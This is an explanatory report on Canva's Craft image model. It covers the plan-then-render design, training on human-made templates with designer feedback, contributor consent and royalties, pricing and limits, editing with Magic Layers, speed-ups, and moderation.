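The poster in the table is 1,600 by 2,000 pixels. The headline's left edge is at 0.10 × 1,600 = 160 pixels and its top edge is at 0.06 × 2,000 = 120 pixels. Its box measures 1,280 by 280 pixels.

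Because the plan uses fractions, it also works for a small preview of the same shape, but it works less well for a different shape. On a square poster 1,600 pixels wide, the loaf's box would shrink from 920 pixels tall to 736 but stay the same width. Craft offers more than 30 aspect ratios, so its planning model probably has to make a new layout for each one.

Now the user asks for the headline to go below the loaf. The headline needs 280 pixels of height, but the gap between the loaf and the date is only 120 pixels, or 0.06 of the image's height. If the planning model moved only the headline, the text would overlap the loaf or the date, so the model also has to move the loaf up, to 0.15, 0.08, 0.85, 0.54. The headline can then take 0.10, 0.60, 0.90, 0.74, with its top edge at 1,200 pixels and its bottom edge at 1,480. The date, the address and the empty space keep their coordinates, and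 the rendering model makes a new image from the revised plan.

### Why a plan could help, and how it could fail

A plan stores the date as a string of characters, so the spelling is settled before any drawing begins. Software can also check whether the text will fit. The date has 25 characters and its box is 832 pixels wide, which leaves about 33 pixels for each character. If the user had asked for a full list of opening hours in the same box, the planning model could have detected that the text wouldn't fit and made more room. The rendering model still needs the ability to draw every letter correctly, which a plan does not provide.

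The plan helps with placement in a similar way. The headline, date and address all start at 0.10, so their left edges align exactly in the plan. The sticker's space has its own entry, which counters image models' tendency to fill areas that nobody mentioned.

The benefit is less certain for edits. After the headline moves, the plan still describes a round sourdough loaf on a board, but many different loaves fit that description. To keep the same loaf, the rendering model needs the earlier image as well as the new plan. Canva has not explained how Craft handles this, and EconoTimes reports that more advanced editing features are still to come. Users can move an element without generating a new image by converting the picture with Magic Layers.

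Planning also creates new kinds of error. If the planning model mistakenly writes "Saturday 7 February", the rendering model will produce the wrong date in perfect lettering. This mistake is harder to spot than a garbled word, and rendering the poster again from the same plan repeats it. The rendering model may also follow a good plan only loosely. Nothing built into an image network forces it to keep a headline inside its box. It learns to do so from examples, and how well it does so depends on its training.

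The extra stage takes time, too, because rendering can't start until there is a plan. That can still save time overall if users need fewer attempts. Suppose rendering takes t_r seconds, planning takes t_p, and a share p₀ of images are usable without a plan and p₁ with one. If every attempt is independent and uses a new plan, the average time to a usable image falls when:

p₁ / p₀ > 1 + t_p / t_r

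If rendering took 10 seconds and planning took 3, the usable share would have to rise by more than 30%, for example from 50% to above 65%. The same formula applies to computing costs if t_p and t_r are in dollars instead of seconds.

### Whether the renderer follows the plan

Three research systems from 2026 test parts of this approach. They are separate from Craft and have no stated connection with Canva, so their results are evidence about the general approach, not about Craft's performance.

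The system closest to the two-stage design is Compo, which Wang, Wei and colleagues at Microsoft Research and several universities present in *From Prompting to Composing* (2026). The user lays out boxes for text and objects on a blank canvas and can paste in pictures that the poster must include. A written description of each element accompanies the canvas. In an automatic mode, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 language model makes the layout from an ordinary request.

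Plans in that mode resemble the bakery example but use pixels from the start. In a sample plan for a poster 1,024 pixels square, the headline "AUTUMN ADVENTURE" has the box 80, 60, 944, 180 and a note to use a bold, condensed typeface in warm gold. A plan can contain at most ten elements, in order of importance. Under its instructions, GPT-5.6 must copy any wording supplied by the user exactly and must not invent dates, prices or venues. This helps prevent mistakes in the plan that would then be faithfully rendered in the image.

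The rendering half of Compo began as an existing image-editing model. To train it to use canvases, Wang and colleagues needed many posters with matching layouts. Paying designers would have cost too much, so they generated about 200,000 posters with other AI models, then used software to find the objects and text in each one and draw the corresponding canvas. They fine-tuned the model on these pairs, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct text, faithful objects and accurate placement.

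Two versions of Compo were compared with more than a dozen general image models and three systems for making posters on 500 new layouts. The better version scored 0.940 out of 1 on sentence accuracy, which counts only text that is exactly right. The best competitor, a poster system called CreatiDesign, scored 0.329.

Placement was measured by intersection over union, which is the area the intended and actual boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the bakery headline came out 40 pixels too low, the boxes would share 240 of the 320 pixels of height they cover together, for a score of 0.75. Compo scored 0.944 on text, against 0.670 for CreatiDesign. A score of 0.944 would put the headline off by about 8 pixels, which is good enough for a poster but not for a design where every edge has to line up.

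These margins exaggerate Compo's lead. Wang and colleagues made the test layouts with the same process as Compo's training data, and the general models had not been trained to use such a canvas. The comparison also leaves out the leading commercial models.

LongCat-Image-Edit, one of the underlying models, had a sentence accuracy of 0.055 when it received the canvas and written instructions without special training. Fine-tuning on canvases raised this to 0.886, and reinforcement learning added the rest of the improvement. Some of the improvement may have come from practice at drawing posters. Even so, the results suggest that a plan is of little use to a rendering model that has not learned to follow one, and that ordinary fine-tuning can provide most of the necessary learning. Canva controls both of Craft's stages, so it could train the second on the output of the first.

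Compo's results also support some caution about targeted edits. Compo was trained, among other things, to keep a pasted picture in the same place and shape while changing only its style and lighting, but it did not preserve pictures perfectly. Its better version scored 0.793 on a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical, slightly ahead of the best competitor's 0.766. The score counts objects that ended up too far from their boxes as zeros, so it understates how well the other objects were preserved.

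None of this measures the quality of automatic planning, because every model in the test received a finished layout. Wang and colleagues also did not test a version of Compo without the canvas, so the experiment can't show how much the plan contributed.

### Whether an added plan improves the picture

*RECOMPOSER* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compares the same image model with and without an added plan. The ReComposer system, built at Apple and Tufts University, shows users a plan they can edit before it makes an image. A language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, first generates questions about anything unclear in the prompt and lists its default assumptions. It then creates separate entries for details such as subject, composition, colours and lettering.

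Each entry has a suitable editor. For instance, the user can drag boxes to change the composition or pick colours from a photograph. A dial sets how strictly the image model should follow each entry, from a loose guide to a fixed constraint. The system then combines everything into one long prompt that includes the box coordinates and preview images of some elements.

Eight professionals tried ReComposer and an ordinary chat interface on tasks from their own work, such as a storyboard and a picture for staff training. They made an average of 11.4 edits with ReComposer and 4.8 with chat. Li and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign that people could keep refining their designs. More edits could also mean that more things needed fixing, but the participants' comments support the researchers' interpretation, and six of the eight wanted to use ReComposer at work. The study was small,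 its participants were first-time users from one American technology company, and the researchers had built ReComposer themselves.

The sessions also show mistakes that a visible plan could help prevent. A marketing manager wanted a clay style but forgot to put it in the chat prompt. The model chose an animated style, and the manager didn't correct it until the researchers pointed it out. In another chat session, a request to zoom in changed the whole layout. ReComposer's list of assumptions gives users a chance to catch the first kind of error before they see a picture, but only if they can read the plan.

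Li and colleagues then had ReComposer plan without a user. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image made the final pictures, either directly from each prompt or from ReComposer's plan, and AI programs scored them. On GenAI-Bench, whose 1,600 prompts test things like counting and comparison, the scores were practically identical, at 0.883 without the plan and 0.884 with it. On Qwen-Image-Bench, whose 1,000 prompts are more complex, the plan lowered the score from 60.2 to 56.9 out of 100. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 2.6 to 4.1 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

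Scores fell for three qualities that planning is supposed to improve. Text accuracy fell the most, by 23.9 points, and the share of images that failed outright on this criterion rose from 23% to 46%. Graphic design fell by 13.2 points and text layout by 10.5.

The result is partly due to how ReComposer passes its plan to the image model. Its preview images often contained placeholder text, which the model copied into the final picture, sometimes in place of the words the user had asked for. Users would normally replace the placeholders before generating an image, so Li and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on the system's performance. A system that passes on only words and coordinates would avoid this fault.

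Gemini 3 Pro Image, which Google markets as Nano Banana Pro, already does some planning of its own. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding a second planner, whose output the image model was not trained to use. It is good evidence that a plan does not automatically improve text or layout, but ReComposer doesn't show whether a planning model and a rendering model do better when they are developed together, as Craft's presumably were.

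### Planning once or repeatedly

Canva says Craft plans an image before rendering it. A designer, by contrast, often places a few elements, looks at the result and then decides what to do next. Lee, Heo and colleagues (2026) at KAIST, a South Korean university, developed PlayGround, a system that works this way.

PlayGround arranges finished images and pieces of text into an editable design but does not draw pictures, so it is relevant mainly to the planning half of Craft. It first finds five existing designs with a similar structure to use as references. Based on the current canvas, a planning model then selects a group of elements that belong together, such as a title and its subtitle, and describes where they should go. A second model proposes five exact layouts for the group. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model that can also interpret images, picks the best one and either accepts it or triggers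 another attempt. The process repeats until every element has a place.

Lee and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-5, to grade the finished designs from 1 to 5. PlayGround's layouts averaged 3.79 on Crello, a collection of templates, compared with 3.34 for VFLM, the best earlier system. The original human designs averaged 4.12, so PlayGround closed more than half the gap between them and VFLM. On a second collection, absent from its training data, PlayGround led on five of the six criteria.

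They also removed or changed parts of the system and averaged all six grades on a sample of Crello designs:

| Version of PlayGround | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Full system | 3.958 |
| No reference designs | 3.901 |
| Whole plan fixed at the start | 3.894 |
| One proposed layout per group instead of five | 3.891 |
| No check of the rendered result | 3.698 |

Fixing the plan at the start lowered the grade by only 0.064. In one example, the fixed plan called for text on a placard in the centre, where there were already photographs, while the normal version put the text in an empty area at the upper left. Removing the check lowered the grade by 0.260, about four times as much. The 0.260 figure may be somewhat inflated, because the model that checks the designs and the one that grades them come from the same company and may share preferences.

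In a simpler version without the references or the check, placing everything at once scored 3.351, placing one element at a time 3.464, and placing related elements together 3.578. Lee and colleagues did not report results for a version without a planner in these tests. From these results, planning everything in advance seems a reasonable choice for a system like Craft, though checking the rendered image afterwards could matter more than refining the plan. Such a check would make every image more expensive to produce, a serious drawback for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

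### Planning in other image models

Craft works in two stages, whereas the simplest image generators feed the encoded prompt straight into a diffusion network and never make a list of elements that a program could check or change. By October 2026, leading models such as Nano Banana Pro also planned their compositions. Li and colleagues cite several research systems that produce a list of objects or a layout before rendering the image, and they note that users mostly can't see these plans. Ideogram and Reve, two companies whose image models are aimed at designers, accept structured layout descriptions as input, according to Wang and colleagues.

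Other researchers have merged planning with drawing. In *Planning Generated Images In Stages*, Lei Zhang and colleagues at Meta and three American universities fine-tune an image generator to plan, draw one element, check it against the prompt and correct it before starting the next. They aim to fix errors in spatial relationships, such as which object is in front, and in details like the number of fingers on a hand.

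Planning before rendering is a sensible design, but some of Craft's competitors use it too. Any technical advantage Craft has is more likely to come from how well its planning model handles layout and how closely its rendering model follows instructions, both of which depend heavily on training.

### What Canva has not disclosed

Canva has not published either model's parameter count or separate times for the two stages. Without the parameter counts, outsiders can't estimate how much computing an image needs or how much of that goes into planning.

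Canva has not said what kind of model does the planning. A language model would be the obvious choice, since the planner has to interpret a request and write text. If Canva adapted an existing one, its claim that it trained Craft from scratch would apply only to the rendering stage. The type of rendering model is also unknown. EconoTimes reports that Canva is using distillation to develop two faster versions, which would fit a diffusion model, but developers distil other kinds of model too.

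Canva also has not said what format the plan takes. It could be a readable list with coordinates, like the bakery example, or a set of internal numbers that only the rendering model can use. A person could easily check a readable plan for a wrong date or overlapping boxes. Internal numbers could carry more information about style and shape, but a person could not correct them directly. Canva has not said whether the rendering model also sees the original prompt, which would let it recover details the planning model missed, or whether anything checks the finished image.

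The most important unknown for users is whether they can see and edit the plan. In ReComposer, most of the benefits that participants described came from seeing and editing it. If Craft doesn't show the plan, a user who dislikes the headline's position has to describe the change in words, which the planning model may misinterpret.

Canva has not released a test of Craft with the planning stage removed. Such a test would give the rendering model the same prompts with and without a plan, then count the spelling mistakes, misplaced elements and unwanted changes after an edit. For a fair comparison, the version without a plan would need its own training, since a model that has always received plans would do badly without them. Until Canva publishes such a test, nobody outside the company can separate the effect of planning from the effects of Craft's training data, its size or the skill of its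 developers.

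## Training on templates and designers' feedback

Canva says it trained Craft on millions of human-made templates from its own content library, rather than mainly on photographs. According to 송, the collection includes text-heavy designs such as posters, presentations, menus, infographics and social media posts. Each template has a design file that Canva's editor uses to draw the picture, unlike the captioned pictures most image models learn from.

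### What the file adds to the picture

*PSDesigner* (Shuai, 2026) lists the information in one kind of layered design file. A text layer holds the wording, font name, size in pixels, colour as three numbers from 0 to 255, and the edges of the text's bounding box. A group layer lists the layers that belong together. Canva has its own file format, but its editor needs similar information.

Suppose a template for a swimming club's flyer has a headline with a date and a price beneath it. The file and the flat picture would give a model different information:

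| Feature | In the file | In the flat picture |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Learn to swim", as 13 characters | Shapes that software has to read |
| Font | Name and size, such as 72 pixels | A guess from the shapes of the letters |
| Left edges of the three lines | 96, 96, 96 | Estimates, such as 95, 98, 96 |
| Gaps between the lines | 24, 24 | Estimates, such as 22, 25 |
| Grouping | Date and price in one group | Only their closeness on the page |

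A model can learn from the file that designers give all three lines exactly the same left edge, while the estimates from the picture suggest only that the edges tend to be close.

The file can also be incomplete. People often build a table or chart from loose lines and text boxes without grouping them, so nothing in the file connects the parts. Canva's engineers turned each page into an image and trained a model to spot tables, diagrams and charts in it. Their software then matches each detected region to the elements inside it. The image was more useful than the file for this kind of grouping, so the best training data would probably combine the two.

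### Whether Canva used the files

Canva has not said whether Craft was trained on the template files, rendered images of the templates, or both.

Craft's rendering model produces pixels, so it must have learned from pictures. The planning model decides on wording and positions, which Canva's template files contain in exact form. A single template could therefore provide the layout as a target for the planner, and the layout paired with the finished picture as an example for the renderer. Wang and colleagues had no such template library when they trained Compo, so they had to generate these pairs artificially. Canva's researchers also had experience with design structure from building the Canva Design Model. They probably used the template files to train Craft, but this is an inference.

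The files would also help with the dummy details in many Canva templates, such as the web address "reallygreatsite.com", which users are meant to replace. A model trained on the pictures alone might learn to put that address on a flyer whenever the prompt gives none. With the files, software can swap in thousands of different names, dates and addresses and redraw the page. The same method can produce examples in languages that few templates use.

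Templates don't come with prompts, however. A title such as "blue swimming flyer" gives much less detail than a real customer's request, so Canva must have obtained fuller descriptions from people or another AI model, though it has not explained how.

### Photographs and other data

gen-ai.news' *Canva Releases AI Image Generator That Wasn’t Trained on Photographs* (2026) goes further in its headline than Canva's reported statement, which leaves room for some photographs. The headline can't be literally true if Canva used complete templates, because many of them contain photographs. A restaurant's menu template may have a picture of a dish, and a business presentation may have portraits of the staff.

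It is less clear whether Canva also used photographs on their own. The number of templates suggests that it used some other images. The first versions of Stable Diffusion learned from roughly two billion captioned images. If Canva had five million templates with an average of ten pages each, it would have 50 million pages, a fortieth as many. The pages of one template also tend to look alike. That could be enough for learning layout, but it seems too few for learning what everything a user might ask for looks like, especially for a model that started from random parameters.

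JJ Fiasson's statement that Craft renders people and landscapes to a high standard also suggests that it was trained on more than templates. Plagiarism Today's *Canva Launches New Suite of AI-Powered Design Tools* reports that the Canva Creators programme accepts photographs and graphics as well as templates, so Canva had a ready supply of such pictures. Canva has published no breakdown of Craft's data, but templates appear to have been the main source, and other images were probably used too.

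### From a designer's choice to a training signal

After the main training, Canva used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and says it used feedback from professional designers. Canva has not said which examples it chose for fine-tuning, but the templates its designers considered best would be an obvious choice.

A template library contains published designs but not discarded drafts, so a model fine-tuned on it sees few examples of mistakes such as a headline in the wrong place. Designers' feedback can supply these examples, because a designer who compares two images rejects one.

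Canva has not described its method, so the following example uses a common one. A model makes two flyers for children's swimming lessons. Flyer A has its headline over plain blue water, while in flyer B the headline runs across a child's face. A designer picks A. Developers use many such choices to train a second program, called a reward model, which gives every image a score r. A standard formula turns two scores into the probability that a designer prefers A:

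P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model first scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.6, the formula gives the designer's actual choice, A, a probability of only 40%. Training changes the reward model's parameters to make that choice more likely. With scores of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, the probability rises to 69%. After training on thousands of choices, the reward model can score images no designer has looked at.

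Reinforcement learning then uses these scores, so a designer's choice can affect training on flyers the designer never saw. For a new prompt, the image model might make four flyers that score 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, with an average of 0.45. Training makes layouts like the first flyer's more likely and layouts like the last one's less likely, in proportion to how far each score is from the average.

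Because Craft has two stages, a choice between A and B doesn't show which stage was at fault. The plan probably caused the problem in flyer B by putting the headline's box over the face, but a badly drawn letter would come from the renderer. Developers can ask designers for their reasons, or compare two renderings of the same plan, where any difference must come from the renderer. Canva has not said whether the feedback went to one stage or both.

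Canva also has not said how many designers took part or how many of their judgements it used in training. Designers and researchers compared more than 25,000 pairs of images, but Canva reports those comparisons as an evaluation of Craft.

### Contributors' consent and pay

Canva has not said what share of Craft's training data came from outside designers in the Canva Creators programme and what share from its own staff.

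Contributors can opt out of AI training on their work. Canva's *Updates to Our Contributor Agreement (Jan 2026)* says that "Creator Brands" can manage their AI and machine learning opt-outs in their privacy settings or through an existing form. The term "opt-out" implies that Canva may use a contributor's work unless the contributor objects. The revised agreement took effect on 14 January 2026, nine months before Craft's release, and Canva treated contributors who left their work published as having accepted it.

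An opt-out also has to come before the model is trained on the template, because deleting the template afterward doesn't remove its influence from the model's parameters, and retraining without it would be very expensive. Canva has not said when it finalized Craft's training data, so a contributor who opted out in the summer of 2026 can't tell whether the request came in time.

The same agreement bars AI-generated content from the library, which supports the description of the templates as human-made. Canva says it may use automated tools to review submissions, but such tools miss some AI-generated work. The description is therefore mostly true, though some templates may be AI-generated.

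When Canva launched Magic Studio in 2023, it promised creators more than $200 million "over the coming years", partly through an AI royalty programme. Plagiarism Today reported then that Canva had not trained its in-house AI tools on creators' content and was expanding the programme to allow such training. Canva has not published how much of the money is for AI training, how it calculates a royalty or whether Craft led to any payments. Divided among five million templates, $200 million would average $40 a template. The average for AI training must be lower if the number of templates is right, since the sum also covers other payments.

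gen-ai.news argues that a company that trains on content it owns or licenses avoids much of the legal trouble over copyrighted photographs. This is broadly right, provided that contributors had the rights to everything they uploaded. A licence does not settle whether the arrangement is fair to them, though. Craft can make a complete poster, so some users will generate one where they would once have picked a contributor's template. The contributor has then helped to train a competitor, and a fair royalty would have to make up for the lost use.

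Adobe trains its Firefly image models on Adobe Stock, its library of contributors' work. Creators can attach a "do not train" preference to a file, but Adobe does not accept files with that preference in Adobe Stock, so anyone who wants to sell there has to allow training. Canva's separate opt-out is better for contributors in this respect, as long as opting out doesn't affect how prominently Canva shows their templates.

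Canva names its content library as the source of Craft's templates, and that library does not include customers' private designs. Sources conflict on whether Canva trains AI on users' designs by default. The *privacy policy update* from Affinity, a design software maker that Canva owns, says that Canva does not train AI on users' content without permission and opts them out by default. Two outside guides, BAA Atlas' *Does Canva (Magic Studio) train on your data?* and Terms.Law's *What Canva AI's Terms Actually Say*, say that training is on by default for free and Pro accounts. Both add that Canva never trains on content from business or education accounts.

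Canva's Terms of Use support the first version. The Phoblographer, a photography site, quotes a clause that allows AI training on a user's content "if you opt-in" through the privacy settings. The guides may have confused this with a second setting that users can turn off, which covers data on how people use Canva, such as popular colours and fonts. But Canva's privacy policy is less clear than its terms. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such policies, reproduces a passage that says users can opt out of AI training "in certain circumstances", which would be unnecessary if they were already out by default. Users can check the setting in their own account.

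The Phoblographer also objects that Canva may share consenting users' data with "trusted third-party partners". Canva says that the shared usage data excludes private designs and that users can withdraw at any time. That answers the complaint about usage data, but opted-in content is different because the clause in the terms extends to Canva's affiliates and some outside service providers.

In November 2026 Canva added an option to turn off its generative AI features. Foley (2026), in *Design software Canva's latest advance is an 'AI off' switch*, treats the option as overdue recognition of a backlash. The new settings also let users see less AI-generated material in the content library (gen-ai.news, *Canva Now Lets Users Turn Off Generative AI Features*, 2026). That could help contributors whose work competes with it, but the settings do not remove anyone's templates from a training set.

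### Whether the designs will look alike

A model trained on templates could produce designs that resemble one another, because it learns the most common patterns best. If most flyers in the library have a centred headline above a photograph, the model will tend to use that layout when a prompt is vague. Canva's contributor rules may strengthen this tendency. Since January 2026, Canva can remove contributors from the programme if they repeatedly miss its quality and participation standards, and some of them may have unusual styles.

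Reinforcement learning can make the effect much stronger. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the model moves away from its earlier behaviour, and a number β sets the size of the penalty. In theory, fully trained models then produce each style in proportion to:

(share before training) × e^(r/β)

Suppose a model makes centred and off-centre flyers equally often, and centred ones score 0.5 higher. By the earlier formula, designers prefer the centred flyer 62% of the time. Training with β = 1 raises centred flyers to 62% of the output. With β = 0.1, they rise to more than 99%, and off-centre flyers almost disappear even though designers prefer them in 38% of comparisons. Canva has not published the settings it used for Craft.

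Comparing images in pairs doesn't reveal whether a model's designs are too similar. A designer who sees two flyers can say which is better, but not whether it looks like the previous fifty winners. A direct test would give Craft the same prompt a hundred times and measure how much the headline positions vary, then measure the same variation in a hundred human-made templates on the same subject. Nobody has published such a test, so there is no evidence yet that Craft's designs are more uniform than those of people or other models.

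Some indirect evidence suggests that users would mind. Canva's report on design trends for 2026, themed "Imperfect by Design", found that searches for a lo-fi look had risen by 527% and searches inspired by do-it-yourself styles by 90%. However, searches for clean layouts and simple branding also grew, by 54%, and growth rates are hard to interpret without the number of searches. The figures suggest that tastes vary, which is a reason for Canva to keep its model's output varied.

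Canva's designs also looked alike before Craft. Two cafés that pick the same template start with the same layout, fonts and colours, so their designs differ only in what the owners change. Craft makes a new image for each request, so it could increase variety among users who would otherwise change little more than the name and date.

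## What Canva released in October 2026

On 22 October 2026, Canva opened Craft to all its users through Dream Lab and to outside developers through a public API. EconoTimes reports that Craft was available worldwide from the start, unlike Canva AI 2.0, which began with a limited preview.

### Limits and prices

There are no confirmed figures for how many Craft images a user can make each month or for the API price per image. The closest available guide to the limits is CostBench's *Canva AI vs Flux Pricing (2026)*, a page on a price-tracking site from May, five months before Craft. It lists 50 AI uses a month on Canva's free plan and 500 on Pro, which cost $15 a month or $120 a year. A Pro subscriber who used all 500 would pay 3 cents per use, or 2 cents on the annual plan, and that price also covers the rest of Canva. Canva may have set different limits for Craft.

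Krea, a rival that sells AI image tools, listed two prices for its own model in its June 2026 price list, *Pay only for what you generate*. The medium version cost 3 cents an image and took about 10 seconds. The large version, which matches Craft's maximum resolution of 2K, cost 6 cents and took about 25 seconds. CostBench lists FLUX1.1 pro, from the German company Black Forest Labs, at 4 cents. At these prices, a developer would pay $30 to $60 for 1,000 images, and Canva would have to charge less than that to compete on price alone.

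Canva had about 234 million free users at the end of 2025. If each of them made 50 images a month at 3 cents an image, the bill would be about $350 million a month, more than Canva's entire monthly revenue. Most people will make far fewer, and running its own model should cost Canva much less than a rival charges. Even so, a small change in the free limit could have a large effect on the total cost.

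### Size, shape and language

Craft's images can reach 2K, which usually means about 2,000 pixels along the longer side. That is enough for a full-HD screen, which is 1,920 pixels wide, but less than ideal for print. Commercial printers commonly ask for 300 pixels per inch, while an image 2,048 pixels long has about 175 per inch on an A4 sheet and 124 on an A3 poster. A photograph of a landscape may still look fine at lower resolution, especially from a distance, but small lettering will look soft.

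Craft offers more than 30 aspect ratios, or proportions of width to height, so users do not have to crop images to fit. Cropping a square social media post to the tall 9:16 shape of a phone screen keeps only 56% of its width, so a headline that spanned 80% of the square would lose both ends. Craft can make the tall version directly, but requesting a second format may produce a different picture, which is a problem for a campaign that needs the same scene in every format.

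Canva says Craft accepts prompts in any language and can write text in images in 55 languages. Writing text requires the model to draw every character correctly, while following a prompt only requires understanding it. A café owner in Seoul could describe a menu in Korean and ask for the dish names in French. "Any language" is probably overstated, since many of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have little written material to learn from.

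Text is also harder to render in some of the 55 languages than in others. Arabic runs from right to left and its letters change shape depending on the letters beside them, while Chinese uses thousands of characters, some of which differ by a single stroke. Accuracy probably depends on how many templates Canva had in each language too, so a business should have a fluent reader check the result.

### One poster from prompt to print

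Suppose a choir asks Dream Lab for a concert poster with a singer against a night sky and the line "Saturday 12 December, 7 pm". Craft returns a flat picture 1,600 pixels wide and 2,000 tall. If the choir then moves the concert to 7:30, Magic Layers offers a way to correct the line and keep the picture. Asking for a new image might change the singer as well as the time.

Canva has not explained in detail how Magic Layers works. Software for this task commonly begins by finding a bounding box for each object. The singer's box might run from 480 to 1,120 pixels across the poster and from 520 to 1,400 pixels down. That is about 18% of the poster, so the software can ignore the rest while it works out the singer's outline. It then makes a mask, a map that marks each pixel in the box as singer or sky, so that the singer can be cut out without the surrounding sky.

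The date has its own box, perhaps 1,040 pixels wide. A text-reading program searches that box for letters, and their height indicates the font size. Where two boxes overlap, for example because the singer's hair covers part of the title, the software has to decide which object is in front. Finally, the software paints sky where the singer and the letters were.

The user can now click on the date and type the correction. The corrected line has 29 characters instead of 26, so at the same font size it grows from 1,040 pixels to about 1,160. If it starts 160 pixels from the left, it ends at 1,320 and leaves a comfortable margin. The editor redraws only the text, so the singer stays the same. But if Magic Layers has picked a slightly different font, the date may no longer match the lettering that Craft drew.

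Craft's plan could make the conversion more accurate, because it already contains the wording and the intended position of each element. Magic Layers also accepts pictures from other sources, so it must be able to work without a plan. It is unclear whether Magic Layers uses Craft's plan when one exists.

The choir can then download the poster for printing or post it online. 송 describes Canva's aim as letting users correct the wording and move objects without leaving the platform. Conversion also helps with print quality, because the date prints sharply at any size once it is real text, although the image of the singer is still limited to the pixels that Craft produced.

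Developers may need a different way to add text. Before Craft's release, the *Changelog* for Connect, Canva's existing interface for letting other programs work with its designs, listed commands for uploading pictures, filling templates with data and exporting the results, but none for generating images or for Magic Layers. A concert hall could generate a background with Craft, upload it, and use Connect to put each concert's title and date into a template. Craft would not draw the text, so there would be no lettering to convert. It is unclear whether Craft's API is part of Connect or separate.

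### Craft and the Canva Design Model

The Canva Design Model produces layers directly, so the date in the choir's request would be a text box from the start, with no need to guess its font or repaint the sky behind it. The Design Model is the more natural choice for a price list or a business presentation, because people will keep changing the text. Craft suits designs in which the lettering is part of the picture, such as a title in neon tubes reflected in a wet street. An ordinary text box can't reproduce that, and Magic Layers can't easily make it editable, since replacing the neon letters with a font would lose the glow and leave the old reflection in the street.

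Craft can also generate the pictures that the Design Model places in its layouts. A user who wants an elaborate title and a reliably correct date could ask Craft for only the title and background, then add the date in the editor.

### How Canva made Craft faster

Canva used distillation to reduce the number of rendering steps and built a special inference engine (the software that runs a trained model) for the planning stage. Canva claims a tenfold gain over the first internal version of Craft.

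One common kind of distillation halves the number of steps in each round. Suppose a slow model, the teacher, changes the brightness of one pixel from 0.80 to 0.65 in one step and to 0.54 in the next. A second model, the student, has to go from 0.80 to 0.54 in a single step. If it first produces 0.60, its error is 0.06, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce the squared error, 0.0036. The same happens for every pixel in many images. The student then becomes the teacher for another round, so three rounds can take a model from 40 steps to 20, then 10, then 5.

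Canva has not published the number of diffusion steps Craft uses. For comparison, developers can choose between 1 and 40 steps for Leonardo.Ai's earlier model, Lucid Origin, according to Cloudflare's developer guide *lucid-origin (Leonardo)*.

Fewer rendering steps do nothing for the planner, and this limits the overall gain. The times below are illustrative:

| Version | Planning | Rendering | Total | Gain |
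|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 seconds | 40 steps, 10 seconds | 13 seconds | – |
| Distilled renderer | 3 seconds | 5 steps, 1.25 seconds | 4.25 seconds | 3.1 times |
| Distilled renderer and faster planner | 0.6 seconds | 5 steps, 1.25 seconds | 1.85 seconds | 7.0 times |

In the second row, the renderer is eight times faster, but the user's wait falls only to about a third of what it was. Planning then accounts for most of that wait, which explains why Canva would build a special engine for it.

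If the planner is a language model, it generates the plan one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. That often takes longer than the arithmetic. Such an engine can save time by storing the parameters with fewer digits, so there is less to read. It can also have a small model predict the next few tokens and the large one check them in one pass. This works best on predictable text, and a plan probably has plenty of it, such as the labels for each element. An engine can also process many users' requests together, which mainly lowers the cost of each request.

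The tenfold figure is plausible, because developers usually get a model working before they optimise it, so the first internal version was probably slow. But it is weak evidence of how fast Craft is. A drop from 100 seconds to 10 would be a tenfold gain, and so would a drop from 20 seconds to 2, but only the second would beat the 10 seconds Krea lists for its medium model. It is also unclear how much of the gain is in the model released in October, because EconoTimes links the distillation and the custom engine to two faster versions that were still in development.

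### Moderation and marking

Craft reaches Canva's users through Dream Lab. Canva Shield, the company's set of AI safety measures, has covered Dream Lab since 2024, according to Startups Magazine's *Canva boosts AI and workplace tools with Dream Lab*. Canva Shield includes automatic moderation, and users can report harmful results. Moderation generally uses one program to check the prompt before generation and block, for example, a request for sexual images of a real person. A second program checks the finished picture, since a harmless prompt can still produce a harmful image. User reports help catch what both programs miss.

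These filters have to catch more when a model can write text well. A poster that announces the wrong polling day contains no violence or nudity, and its prompt may contain no suspicious words. A filter would have to read the poster and know the real date to recognise the problem. Magic Layers creates another gap, because a user could generate a genuine-looking public notice with harmless wording, convert it and type in a false message. A check on Craft's output would happen too early to catch this, so Canva would also need to check finished designs.

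Marking AI images could help people who see them later. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata to images from gpt-image-1, an older model in its API. C2PA is an industry standard for storing a signed record of how an image was made in the image file. The record is easy to lose because a screenshot doesn't include it. It is unclear whether Craft's images carry such a record. If they do, Canva also has to preserve it through Magic Layers and when exporting the final design, where the image becomes a new file.

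OpenAI lets developers who use gpt-image-1 through its API choose between standard and less restrictive moderation. There is no confirmed information on whether Craft's API has a similar setting or applies the same checks as Dream Lab.

### What Canva promised for later

According to 久遠, the two faster versions are called Craft-fast and Craft-ultrafast. Canva says they will reduce both the cost of generating images and the wait. They would be most useful for early drafts, when a user wants to see many ideas and will discard most of them. Quality may drop, since a model with very few steps has fewer chances to correct mistakes, and small lettering is likely to degrade first. A user could pick an idea from the fast version's drafts and then generate the final image with the full model, though the two models may produce different images from the same prompt.

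Canva also plans to connect Craft to AI assistants through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets assistants use outside software. Someone writing a newsletter with a chatbot could then ask it for a banner, and the chatbot would send the request to Craft. EconoTimes reports that Canva's MCP server is coming soon, while 久遠 reports that Canva plans to add support for Craft to that server. 久遠's account is more likely, because Canva already offered an MCP server to assistants such as Claude in 2025.

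Reference images are also on the list. Dream Lab accepted them when it ran on Phoenix, the older model, but Craft doesn't yet. Until Canva adds the feature, a company can't give Craft a picture of its mascot or product and has to insert the real picture afterwards in the editor.

When EconoTimes reported on the launch, Canva had given no release dates for the faster versions or the MCP connection. It is unclear whether these or the reference images had been released by early December.

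## How Craft compares with other companies' image models

Canva's best evidence that Craft is competitive is that it debuted fourth among image generation models on DesignArena, a public site where visitors vote on the output of AI models. Voting is useful here because software can't reliably tell which of two posters looks better. The significance of the ranking depends on who votes, which prompts are used, and how the site turns votes into ratings.

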